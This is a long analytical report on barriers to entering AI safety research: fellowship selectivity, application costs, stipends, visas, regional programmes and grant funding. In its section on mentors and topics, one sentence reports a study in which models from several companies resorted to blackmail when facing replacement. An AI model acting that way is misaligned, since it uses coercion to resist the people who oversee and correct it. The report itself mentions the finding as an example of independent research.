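Fellowships have become much harder to get into. MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025. In that last round, 4.3% is the share of everyone who submitted the first form, and about 7% of those who completed every stage got in. Pivotal usually admits about 3% of applicants. The Future Impact Group's fellowship, which newcomers could join fairly easily in 2023, now admits fewer than 2%.

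MATS has added places, but the number of applicants has grown much faster. In winter 2023–24, it had 429 applicants and 63 fellows. In summer 2025, it had 98 fellows and an acceptance rate of 4.3%, which implies about 2,300 applicants.

These rates understate an applicant's chance of getting a place in at least one fellowship, because the same people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, which have 40 places each. Each fellowship admits 4% of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 20% of the applicants get one.

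There are also many places in total. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates the number of people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, not counting governance programmes, which probably add several hundred more. Yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few in governance that had plenty of applicants.

Mentors' limited time may explain some of the empty places. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Hurried screening may explain others, since a few fellowships receive thousands of applications per round. Reviewing 3,000 applications at ten minutes each would take one person more than twelve weeks of full-time work.

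People disagree about whether stricter selection has produced better fellows. MATS staff say that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements have all improved. One critic replied that the typical fellow has become worse, because many now have little idea why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors cared only about machine learning skill. MATS agrees that more of its mentors now care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, but considers this a good thing. Its staff also think that people who develop new agendas make up a shrinking share of each round, although their number has grown with the programme. If so, selection has come to favour people who carry out research well over those who develop new agendas, for reasons unrelated to money, residence or contacts.

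### One application, step by step

Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, choosing one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who pass then apply to "streams" within a track, each run by one or more mentors around their own agenda. They can apply to as many streams as they like. Depending on the stream, they answer the mentors' questions, take a coding test, complete a work test or have an interview. MATS also sends their referees a form to fill in instead of writing a letter. For summer 2026, the general form was due on 18 January and MATS made its decisions between mid-March and early April, so most successful applicants waited at least two months for an answer.

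One student who applied to a recent MATS round recorded spending 22 hours on the application: four on the general form (MATS estimates one or two), 13 on questions for individual streams, two on the coding test and three on a work test. The student also needed two references, and got them from a professor and a former manager who had both supervised their research. They scored full marks on the coding test and received the work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to, but MATS did not offer them a place. In winter 2023–24, 40% of fellows had full marks on the coding test, compared with 15% of applicants, and mentors turned down some people who had them.

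At a 7% chance of success, 22 hours per application comes to about 314 hours per offer (22 ÷ 0.07), or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. This figure is rough because the hours and the rate come from different rounds. The student heard that the acceptance rate in their own round was 8%, which would lower the figure to 275 hours.

Early rejection also lowers the actual time applicants spend per offer, because many never reach the work test. A better estimate takes the average time spent by everyone who starts an application and divides it by the share who get in. If everyone spends two hours on a first form, and the 30% who pass it spend another 20 hours, the average is eight hours. If 4.3% of starters get in, applicants spend about 186 hours in total for each offer. Early rejection saves applicants a lot of work, but it means that most are judged on a short form alone.

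The time spent per offer also varies greatly between applicants. The same student applied to seven programmes, spent about 61 hours in total and received three offers, or one for every 20 hours. They could reuse many of their answers, and Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, accepted the coding score and references they had already submitted to MATS. A weaker applicant could spend the same 61 hours and get no offers. Luck also mattered. One of the three offers came from SPAR, a part-time remote programme, which had first rejected the student through a misunderstanding. The mistake was discovered only because two mentors who had interviewed the student got in touch to ask what had happened.

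Some programmes ask for much less. Applying to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, took the student three and a half hours, including two interviews, and only applicants who passed the first round had to provide references. Pivotal has shortened its main form, which now takes less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then record a video interview, complete a task for the mentor and have a personal interview.

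Pivotal shortened the form partly because of its own calculations. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that low admission rates put too many people off. In a simplified form of its model, applying is worthwhile if

*pV* > *hw*,

where *p* is the chance of admission, *V* is how much more the fellowship is worth to the applicant than what they would otherwise do, *h* is the hours the application takes and *w* is the value of an hour. Someone who values their time at £20 an hour and spends ten hours on a 3.5% chance should apply if *V* is more than about £5,700.

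Joseph, the programmer in Kampala, has to subtract his lost salary and the risk of not finding another job from *V*. He also has less free time than Ruth in Oakland, which raises *w*. Even with the same chance of admission, applying may be worthwhile for her but not for him. If he doesn't apply, the programme will have no record that he considered it.

Some mentors judge people by their work instead. Neel Nanda supervises interpretability research at MATS, and *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes his five-week online phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom go on to twelve weeks in Berkeley. Selection for the Berkeley phase depends largely on a research project that participants complete in pairs during the last two weeks online, which lets people without well-known referees show what they can do. But those two weeks are full-time, so someone with a job has to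 take leave for about a one-in-four chance of a place. In the winter 2023–24 round, MATS paid 24 participants $4,800 each for the online phase and paid 15 others nothing because it was short of money.

Most applications end in rejection, and few applicants learn how close they came. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, many of them addressed to the writer or the writer's colleagues. Almost all the letters advise people to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which doesn't help someone who has already taken its courses. A few organisations do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and Lateral Workshop tells the best of those it rejects that they were among the top candidates. The studies of grant applicants suggest that telling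 people they came close, which takes little effort, could stop some able people from giving up.

### What fellowships pay and who still cannot take one

Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week is about three times the $1,250 a week that MATS paid in summer 2026. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, so the gap is smaller than the stipends suggest. Pivotal's stipend works out at £670 to £890 a week, plus help with housing.

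Computing budgets have grown faster than stipends. In autumn 2026 MATS gave each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, nearly twice the summer rate, while its stipend fell slightly. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing. This money allows larger experiments, but fellows cannot spend it on childcare or rent at home.

MATS reports that after its summer 2023 round, when it paid participants $40 an hour, it asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have come. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come without a stipend. MATS then cut the rate to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which was enough for 85% of the alumni. The savings let it admit about 18 more people.

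MATS acknowledged that a survey of alumni misses everyone the stipend kept away, and it had heard of one such person. Some alumni who named low figures said they had savings, other funding or a job to go back to, so their answers are a poor guide to what people without these things need. The 15% who wanted more than $4,800 are more informative than the average, because they were good enough to get in and said the new rate would have kept them out. If most of them were parents or people supporting relatives, the cut funded more places but narrowed the range of people who could take them.

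Some people cannot leave home for ten weeks, whatever the stipend, including many parents and carers, as well as employees who cannot get long leave and would have to resign. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week. It will consider 20 hours for "exceptionally strong candidates" with other major responsibilities, but not for those who need an American visa to attend in Berkeley. It also allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Five of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 took part entirely remotely.

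These exceptions help some people, but they hold parents to a higher standard than people without children. A mother who is as good as the average fellow, and could do the research in 20 hours a week over a longer period, does not qualify to work part-time, so the full-time rule is an entry barrier for her. Almost half of the fellows in winter 2023–24 were students, who can often interrupt their studies more easily than a parent can leave a job. We do not know what share of applicants were students, so we cannot tell whether the rule favoured students or whether they were more interested.

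SPAR pays no stipend, but people can take part from anywhere without leaving their jobs, and it accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025. Joseph could do a SPAR project in the evenings, but he would then have to compete for a job or a full-time fellowship against people who had done nothing but research for three months.

### Where fellows go next

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and the governance programme GovAI. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) listed at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 did one afterwards.

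MATS alumni were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS (15%) than after it (7%), while ERA alumni were more likely to do one after ERA (20%) than before it (10%). The ERA figures suggest that some people use it as a step towards more competitive programmes. Others go the opposite way. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists one fellow with a doctorate who had already completed MATS and LASR, a technical fellowship in London.

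Cumulative advantage could produce these figures, since one fellowship may make the next easier to get. But Clay's data include only people who got in, so they don't show how many applicants had done a fellowship before. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and 15 of those admitted have done an earlier fellowship. If 100 applicants had done one, 15% of them got in, compared with 4.5% of everyone else. If 300 had done one, both groups got in at the same 5% rate, and the earlier fellowship gave no advantage.

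Even a large gap could reflect ability rather than the effect of admission, because the first programme presumably chose good people. Comparing narrowly accepted with narrowly rejected applicants could separate the two explanations, but only with a record of all their later applications, including the unsuccessful ones. Several programmes would have to share their records, since someone MATS rejects may apply to Pivotal next.

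In Clay's data, seven in eight alumni listed no earlier fellowship, so most places went to people who were new to this kind of programme. Some people may take a second fellowship because, as one reader pointed out, they need six months of paid training to change careers, and two three-month fellowships provide it. Still, when places are scarce, each second fellowship takes a place that a newcomer could have had.

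Cumulative advantage is clearest after admission. MATS took about one applicant in 23 in summer 2025, but in recent rounds it has accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension of six to twelve months. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension applicants in its last round. A much higher rate is reasonable, because fellows have already passed a strict selection and had weeks to prove themselves. But one early decision can lead to more than a year of funded research, while someone who just missed admission gets no funding. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time.

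Clay estimates that about 80% of fellowship alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another 4.5%, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye which jobs counted, so he warns against relying on the exact numbers. MATS also reports 80% for its alumni who finished before 2025.

LinkedIn data probably overstates how many alumni stay in the field, because people who leave have less reason to list the fellowship. Suppose 600 of 1,000 alumni stay and 400 leave. If half of those who stay list the fellowship, but only a fifth of those who leave do, a researcher will find 300 people who stayed and 80 who left. The retention rate will appear to be 79% when it is actually 60%. People are also less likely to list an introductory programme than a famous one, so Clay's figure for earlier fellowships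 may be too low.

Even a correct retention rate would include people who would have entered the field anyway. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the fellowship. Eight said alignment research with another mentor. Many of the others mentioned ordinary technical jobs, coursework or independent research. This suggests the fellowship changed what most of them did for a few months, but not necessarily which field they ended up in.

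### Choosing mentors also chooses topics

Fellows mostly study what their mentors study, so a programme decides much of what its fellows will study when it chooses mentors. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers scored the mentors out of ten. Advisers mostly scored people in their own areas, and the typical mentor received scores from four of them. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged seven or more. It also accepted some who scored between five and seven to make the research more varied, partly because it thought the advisers might share certain biases.

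MATS calls this system a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows and fellows often choose their projects. It promised the advisers anonymity so that they could be frank. After a reader objected that this left outsiders unable to judge the process, MATS published some of the advisers' names.

MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, and relatively many of the applicants who worked on testing AI systems or keeping them under control. Interpretability had made up 44% of fellows' research in winter 2023–24, and MATS had then announced that it would reduce that share and set up a board of advisers to help choose mentors. For summer 2024 it planned to cut interpretability to 35% and raise research on oversight and control from 17% to 27%.

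Interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and would-be mentors, so the planned change did not come from a change in who applied. MATS, as a gatekeeper, was trying to make research less concentrated than applicants' preferences would have made it. It noted that a programme with about 60 fellows could unintentionally steer the whole field, which it put at about 500 technical researchers.

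While preparing its next two rounds, MATS approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring, and seven expressed interest. Its staff thought that specialised governance fellowships had already recruited many of the others. They also suspected that some did not want to be associated with Berkeley's AI safety community. If they were right about that, the community's reputation reduced the pool of mentors, which limited what fellows could study before any of them applied.

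Fellows also have reasons to prefer quick, well-defined projects. One mentor wanted his fellows to spend three months mainly thinking, as he had done as an intern, but recognised that a finished paper would do more for their careers. One potential applicant, who couldn't program and was new to AI, looked for a mentor who would support open-ended thinking about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the potential applicant was unsure whether to apply.

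Programmes publish their projects before they admit anyone, so researchers can study what mentors want separately from what fellows want. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorted the projects and streams of MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp by theme. He had been applying for AI safety jobs, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet by a senior researcher. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One aimed to detect signs of deception inside a model, and another sought lessons from existing regulation for screening synthetic DNA orders. Applicants had a wide choice of questions, all written by mentors. If a programme also asked applicants to propose questions before seeing the list, it could find out which of the applicants' interests no mentor shared.

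AI companies set fellows' research questions most directly. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its mentors pitch ideas that fit the company's research priorities, and each fellow chooses one to develop with the mentor. OpenAI scheduled a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, with its own staff as mentors. Its priority areas include robustness, ethics, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Companies also take part in independent programmes. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups that could host the programme's 120 fellows, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

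A company that sets the research question can still get an unflattering answer. Fellows at Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated workplaces and found that models from several companies would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. But Anthropic's programme is for empirical research, and its mentors seem unlikely to propose studying whether the company should stop building more capable models. An applicant who wants to study that would have to look for a mentor elsewhere.

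## Location and visas: evidence on researchers outside the main hubs

Most of the fellowships described so far take place in or near the San Francisco Bay Area or London. MATS runs in both, and most of its fellows have worked from Berkeley. In McAleese's count of about 600 technical workers, 151, or about a quarter, worked for four organisations based in the same two areas: the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind in London, Anthropic in San Francisco, and METR in Berkeley.

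The share of researchers who live in the hubs is harder to estimate. McAleese counted staff by organisation, not by where they lived, and Google DeepMind employs people in several countries. A tally of job advertisements by city would show where newcomers can find work but would miss jobs that employers fill through acquaintances. Counting authors' affiliations would include more academics, though a company's name on a paper often doesn't reveal the city. Any count that starts from organisations well known in the hubs will also tend to overstate how concentrated the field is.

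### Visas for fellows

Many foreign fellows in Berkeley come on a J-1, an American visa for educational and research exchanges. It allows a stipend but requires an approved sponsor. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme provides J-1 visas for fellows who are not American. Its winter 2027 round pays a stipend of $19,200 ($1,600 a week) and covers travel and housing. Offers go out by mid-November and the round starts on 19 January, so a fellow has about nine weeks to complete the paperwork, get an American embassy appointment and receive a decision.

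If the embassy refuses a visa to Joseph, the programmer in Kampala, MATS can probably find him a desk in London. But it gives no visa support there, so this mainly helps people who already have the right to be in Britain. Joseph doesn't, and Ugandans need a visa even for a short visit. He could still take part remotely if his mentor agreed.

Joseph would have trouble getting a British visa on his own. The Skilled Worker visa requires a licensed employer and a salaried job, and a three-month fellowship usually isn't one. The Global Talent visa needs no employer, but most applicants must convince an endorsing body that they are leaders in their field or likely to become so. An established professor can meet that test much more easily than someone trying to enter a field.

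Some holders of J-1 exchange visas must spend two years in their home country before they can get an ordinary American work visa, unless they obtain a waiver. Whether the rule applies depends on who paid for the exchange and whether the home country is officially short of the holder's skills.

### Visas for jobs and the $100,000 fee

The usual visa for a permanent job in the United States is the H-1B, which the employer has to apply for. The basic limit is 65,000 a year (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Companies normally register candidates in March for jobs that start in October, and there are usually more candidates than visas. MATS's winter fellowship ends on 10 April 2027. A company that decided that week to hire a fellow from abroad would have to wait until March 2028 to register them, and the fellow could not start on an H-1B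 until October 2028, almost 18 months after the fellowship ended.

Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit and can apply at any time, which may give some AI safety nonprofits an advantage over companies. The O-1 visa has no annual limit but is for people of "extraordinary ability". Applicants show this with evidence such as prizes, publications and high pay, so the visa becomes easier to get as a career advances.

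In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B petitions. Under the U.S. State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), consulates could issue a visa on a new petition only if the employer had paid. According to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026), the fee applied mainly to workers who were outside the country without a valid H-1B. Someone already in the United States could generally switch from another visa without the employer paying it. An employer would therefore have owed $100,000 for hiring a researcher in Kampala, but nothing extra for an equally good Ugandan finishing a degree in California.

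By late September 2026 the government could not collect the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. On 8 June, in a case brought by 20 states, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress never authorised. An appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling. The government then confirmed that it would comply while the ruling stood, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026). A federal judge in California has also thrown out the policies behind the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

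The fee could still return. Trump extended his order by a year in September, Reuters reported in *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The law firm Ogletree notes that a court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, and that decision is also under appeal. Brown Immigration Law expects the Massachusetts case to continue into 2027. The immigration service has separately proposed a fee of more than $103,000 for some petitions that count towards the annual limit.

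For a nonprofit that pays a junior researcher $120,000 a year, a $100,000 fee would add the equivalent of 28% of salary over a three-year appointment. A rich AI company could pay it more easily. The uncertainty alone may put off a small employer, which cannot tell what a foreign candidate will cost. If the fee came back in its original form, it would also be an example of cumulative advantage, because people who had already reached the United States to study would be far cheaper to hire than people who had not.

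### Government posts

Citizenship matters most for government jobs. The United States reserves most federal jobs for its citizens and, with rare exceptions, gives security clearances only to them. Britain opens many civil service posts to Irish and Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work there. Uganda belongs to the Commonwealth, so Joseph's nationality would not rule him out of these posts, but he would still need a visa. The usual clearance for sensitive work would be another obstacle, since officials normally want to check about five years of residence in Britain.

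There are good reasons for such rules when a job involves secrets. But they can also keep out able people whose work would involve nothing secret, such as testing publicly available models. They also limit which governments a person can advise. A Kenyan expert on AI policy may find it easier to work for Kenya's government than for the American or British one, even though most companies that build frontier models are American.

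### Programmes elsewhere

People who cannot move to a hub can sometimes find a programme closer to home. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town and Condor Camp in Brazil have all trained newcomers to the field. In early 2026 the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, which ran on little money, offered seven weeks of in-person meetings followed by three weeks of support to finish projects. Fellows had to attend every Saturday and could also come in on one weekday. Most were expected to spend five to ten hours a week on a project, which would have allowed many to keep their jobs.

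The fellowship provided lunch, a place to work and computing for experiments, but no stipend or housing. It could pay for flights within Australia and New Zealand for its best candidates. It set a much higher bar for applicants from elsewhere and could not help them with visas. The fellowship therefore removed the need to move to California but still had a smaller geographic requirement.

The Sydney fellowship's first in-person round had five fellows. Three now work in AI safety, and a fourth co-founded an organisation concerned with existential risk before moving on. The organisers point out that this does not show that the fellowship caused these outcomes, and that the field has since become more competitive. With only five fellows, the result is also compatible with a long-run success rate from about 15% to 95%, so we cannot tell whether Sydney does better or worse than MATS, which reports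 that 80% of its earlier alumni work in the field.

The organisers do not say whether the three stayed in Australia. Moving to London may be the best result for an individual, but how many people stay matters to a region because newcomers need local supervisors. Suppose a programme trains ten researchers a year, half of them leave for a hub at once, and a fifth of the local group leaves each year after that. The group will level off at 25 people, when it gains five and loses five a year. If eight of the ten leave at once, it will level off at ten. A programme that loses most of its graduates can therefore widen entry to the field for years without creating a lasting centre of research.

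Europeans outside Britain have faced a milder version of the problem. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, which dates from the early years of the fellowships, Adam Shimi, then coordinating mentors for the part-time research programme AI Safety Camp, proposed a research centre in the European Union. He said funding was hard to get without personal recommendations, and thought a European centre could assess people who had no friends in the American and British community. He also said independent researchers in France had to deal with complicated taxes, set aside their own money in case they lost their income, and find landlords who would accept a tenant without an employment contract.

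### China

The number of Chinese fellows in Berkeley or London is a poor guide to how much AI safety research China does. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory all have people who work on the safety of AI models, with salaries, computers and students provided in China. A doctoral student in Beijing who never applies to MATS may not need it, so even very strict American visa rules could have no effect on whether she enters the field.

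Estimates of concentration depend heavily on whether they include Chinese researchers. In a hypothetical Western count of 1,100 researchers, with 700 in the two main hubs, the hubs' share would be 64%. Adding 500 Chinese researchers would reduce it to 44%. Anyone doing a real count would also have to decide who qualifies as a safety researcher. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a laboratory's safety staff may include people who stop models from producing politically forbidden text.

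Visas and language especially affect contact between Chinese and Western researchers. Chinese scientists need a visa to spend a summer in Berkeley, and Western scientists who don't read Chinese will miss some of the work done in Beijing. Employers are also short of Mandarin speakers, which makes contact harder.

### Do researchers need to be in the same place?

Much of what a new researcher has to learn is hard to write down. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in the same early interviews that the hardest part of training people was giving them a working picture of AI and its risks. He thought the easiest way to acquire one was to copy it from another person, because a newcomer can't ask a text questions. MATS strongly encourages people to attend in person for a similar reason, as it regards daily contact with other fellows and the wider community as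 a core part of the programme.

Hubinger's reasoning supports regular conversation more than living in Berkeley. He gave each of his 14 trainees half an hour a week at first, and MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. These meetings could be held by video. Video is less suited to replacing the unplanned conversations in which fellows hear about jobs or find collaborators.

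The results of remote programmes are hard to interpret. The Sydney fellowship held its second round online, and its organisers judged it "much less effective" than the first. However, they called this view subjective, and several participants from the online round now work professionally in AI safety. MATS lets fellows do its extension remotely if their mentors endorse this, which suggests that it considers attending in person most important at the beginning.

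Whether remote fellowships are worthwhile also depends on whether money or mentors' time is scarcer. Suppose a remote fellow costs 60% as much as one in Berkeley and produces 75% as much research. Each dollar then buys 25% more research remotely, but each hour of a mentor's time yields 25% less. Employers say supervisors are scarcer than money, which favours Berkeley. But remote programmes can reduce this shortage by also recruiting mentors who live far from the hubs.

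In most rounds, some admitted fellows probably miss Berkeley because an embassy is slow to issue their visas. A programme could test how being there affects fellows' later work by comparing these fellows with others from the same country whose visas came in time. This would be a better test than looking at fellows who choose to stay at home, who may have children or jobs that affect their work wherever they live.

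One drawback of hubs is that newcomers who learn by copying the views of the people around them will pick up mistakes as easily as insights. In Zollman's model, some distance between groups can keep a neglected idea alive for longer. A remote programme provides little of this distance if all its mentors are in Berkeley, because its fellows in Kampala or Sydney will learn the same views by video.

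Researchers can meet without moving to a hub. An interviewee known as Janus suggested temporary events, such as two weeks of working side by side. Organisers could hold these in countries that are easy to enter. Another interviewee, JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at the charity AI Safety Support, wanted funders to also support less proven researchers. But he thought they might have to work from home or in a separate office to avoid pulling the community down. Some people may therefore be outside the hubs because the community prefers it.

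### Do topics differ by region?

If location affects what people study, researchers with the same training and similar jobs should choose different questions in different regions. Researchers in Kampala, for example, might more often test models in African languages or study what a country should do when it depends on AI systems built abroad. No one appears to have measured such a difference across the field.

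ERA's list of fellows for summer 2026 offers a few hints about how researchers' backgrounds relate to what they study. Of the 24 projects, two were about China, two about Britain and one about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A lawyer who qualified in India took the EU project, and a former employee of Ukraine's foreign ministry worked on how British public services should report AI incidents. An engineer who had helped build an Indian language model and worked on its safety in 22 languages studied how models behave depending on what they believe about oversight. One of the China projects went to someone who had taught at the University of Hong Kong, but the other went to a recent American graduate who had spent a year in Taiwan.

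These fellows did not simply choose topics tied to where they came from. Their mentors may have influenced their choices, or the fellows may have wanted to work on the rules and models that matter most internationally. Given the engineer's case, we shouldn't assume that Joseph would test models in Luganda once admitted. But all 24 fellows came through one British programme, and people who stayed in India or Ukraine might choose differently.

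A proper study would have raters classify projects without knowing where the researchers lived, then compare people with the same discipline and level of experience. If 20% of researchers in one region worked on a topic and 10% did in another, the study would need about 200 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It should also follow people who move. If Joseph studied Luganda in Kampala and switched to interpretability soon after reaching Berkeley, the cause would more likely be the place than the person, and admitting more people like him to Berkeley would do little to broaden the field's research.

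## Grant records: who pays for research, and for which topics

Fellowships, research nonprofits and independent researchers in AI safety mostly depend on grants, so the people who award grants help decide who can stay in the field and what they work on. Philanthropists gave the field about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and a former employer of the profile's author.)

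The estimates below, in millions of dollars, come from public grant lists and the funders' own announcements.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | 43 |

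Some entries include money for other causes, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The 2026 figures are especially rough. Longview's, for example, is double the amount it directed in the first half of the year.

Coefficient's figure for 2026 may be too high. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that he expected about $1 billion for AI from its main donors. But TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has put its total giving for the year at $2 billion, about half of it for global health charities. The other $1 billion would have to pay for work on farm animals, pandemics and economic growth as well as AI.

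Government funding is harder to add up because much of it pays for staff at public institutes and isn't recorded as grants. Grants to outside researchers have been small by comparison. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Coefficient. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with contributions from companies and philanthropists.

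Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on their own safety research. One estimate put four companies' combined spending in 2023 at $19 million to $54 million, but it relied on guesses about team sizes. If companies now employ 500 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each, they spend $500 million a year before paying for any computing, which is more than Coefficient gave in 2025. The companies themselves might struggle to produce a figure because safety work can overlap with commercial work. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explained that it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

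### One dominant funder

Coefficient provided 73% of the philanthropic total for 2025, nearly seven times as much as Longview, the next largest listed funder. If the 2026 estimates are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 56%.

Decisions about individual grants are spread more evenly across funders than the money is. Coefficient listed 226 AI grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund, an open platform where anyone can post a proposal, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. Joseph needs only a few months' pay, so small funders could matter more to him than their share of the money suggests. But they are less dependable. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 or more to individuals, was in transition in mid-2026, and applicants faced possible delays.

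An adviser to wealthy donors has argued that two funders the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. A nonprofit that gets most of its money from a single funder can close because one person at that funder loses confidence in it. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Nobody else can afford to fund what a dominant funder overlooks, so its mistakes affect the whole field. The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, and many recipients had to return their grants.

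His proposal could make both good but unusual projects and harmful ones more likely to get funded. Suppose that any one funder has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual project. With two funders who judge independently, the project has a 51% chance of getting money. But if each funder also has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so rises to 19% with two funders and 65% with ten. The adviser thinks a handful of funders who compare notes could avoid most of this danger, but comparing notes would also make their judgements less independent and so reduce the benefit to unusual projects.

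New funders may not be very independent of existing ones. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation will probably recruit them from an existing one. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, hired one of its programme leaders from Coefficient. The adviser also acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter, since he runs a fund and sells advice to donors.

### How a grant is made

Muehlhauser describes three kinds of grant at Coefficient. Some fund proposals that people send in, often in response to an open call. Others renew support for existing recipients. For the third kind, staff identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and look for someone to run it. According to 80,000 Hours, one grantmaker flew abroad to persuade a researcher to leave his company and help run an AI safety organisation.

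In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved partly towards seeking out projects. Its technical team's giving had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, helped by a detailed open call and a faster approval process. In Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger expected some teams to keep responding to proposals while others put more effort into creating new organisations. He warned that, because creating organisations takes more staff time at first, total AI giving might not rise much in 2026. Two months later, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had closed its open call for AI governance to free staff for finding founders. Other calls were still open in the summer.

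A grantmaker assessing a proposal asks whether the project would be useful and whether the applicants could carry it out. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate cost-effectiveness. They mostly rely on rules of thumb, instinct, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They also consult people who have worked with the applicant and experts who can judge the applicant's past work. One grantmaker looks for the fact that would let him reject a proposal most quickly, so he can concentrate on the strongest ones.

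The wait for funding varies widely. Manifund can pay within days, while Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four rounds a year, allowed two months between its first deadline and its recommendations. Speed matters most to applicants with other options. Coefficient once funded two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation, and the grantmaker thought they would have accepted other job offers if the decision had taken longer.

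Unknown applicants can still get grants, but checking them takes time that grantmakers lack. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants. He regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to study them. If it takes 20 hours to check a stranger who wants $50,000 and 50 hours to review a known organisation that wants $5 million, a grantmaker awards $2,500 per hour of work for the first and $100,000 for the second. Under pressure to spend a growing budget, she will probably review the organisation.

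Some readers doubted that staff were so scarce. One named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to rely less on Coefficient, some would spend extra money on less valuable work, and others are waiting for a review. Another reader divided about 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and thought that 28 per grantmaker was manageable. But that calculation excludes people who would join the field if someone funded them, and entry barriers affect those people most.

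Grantmakers who go looking for founders could help or hurt outsiders. If they search at conferences and among friends of friends, they will find Ruth in Oakland before Joseph. Yet Muehlhauser says that much of Coefficient's success with new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks. An open call at least gives Joseph a way to put himself forward.

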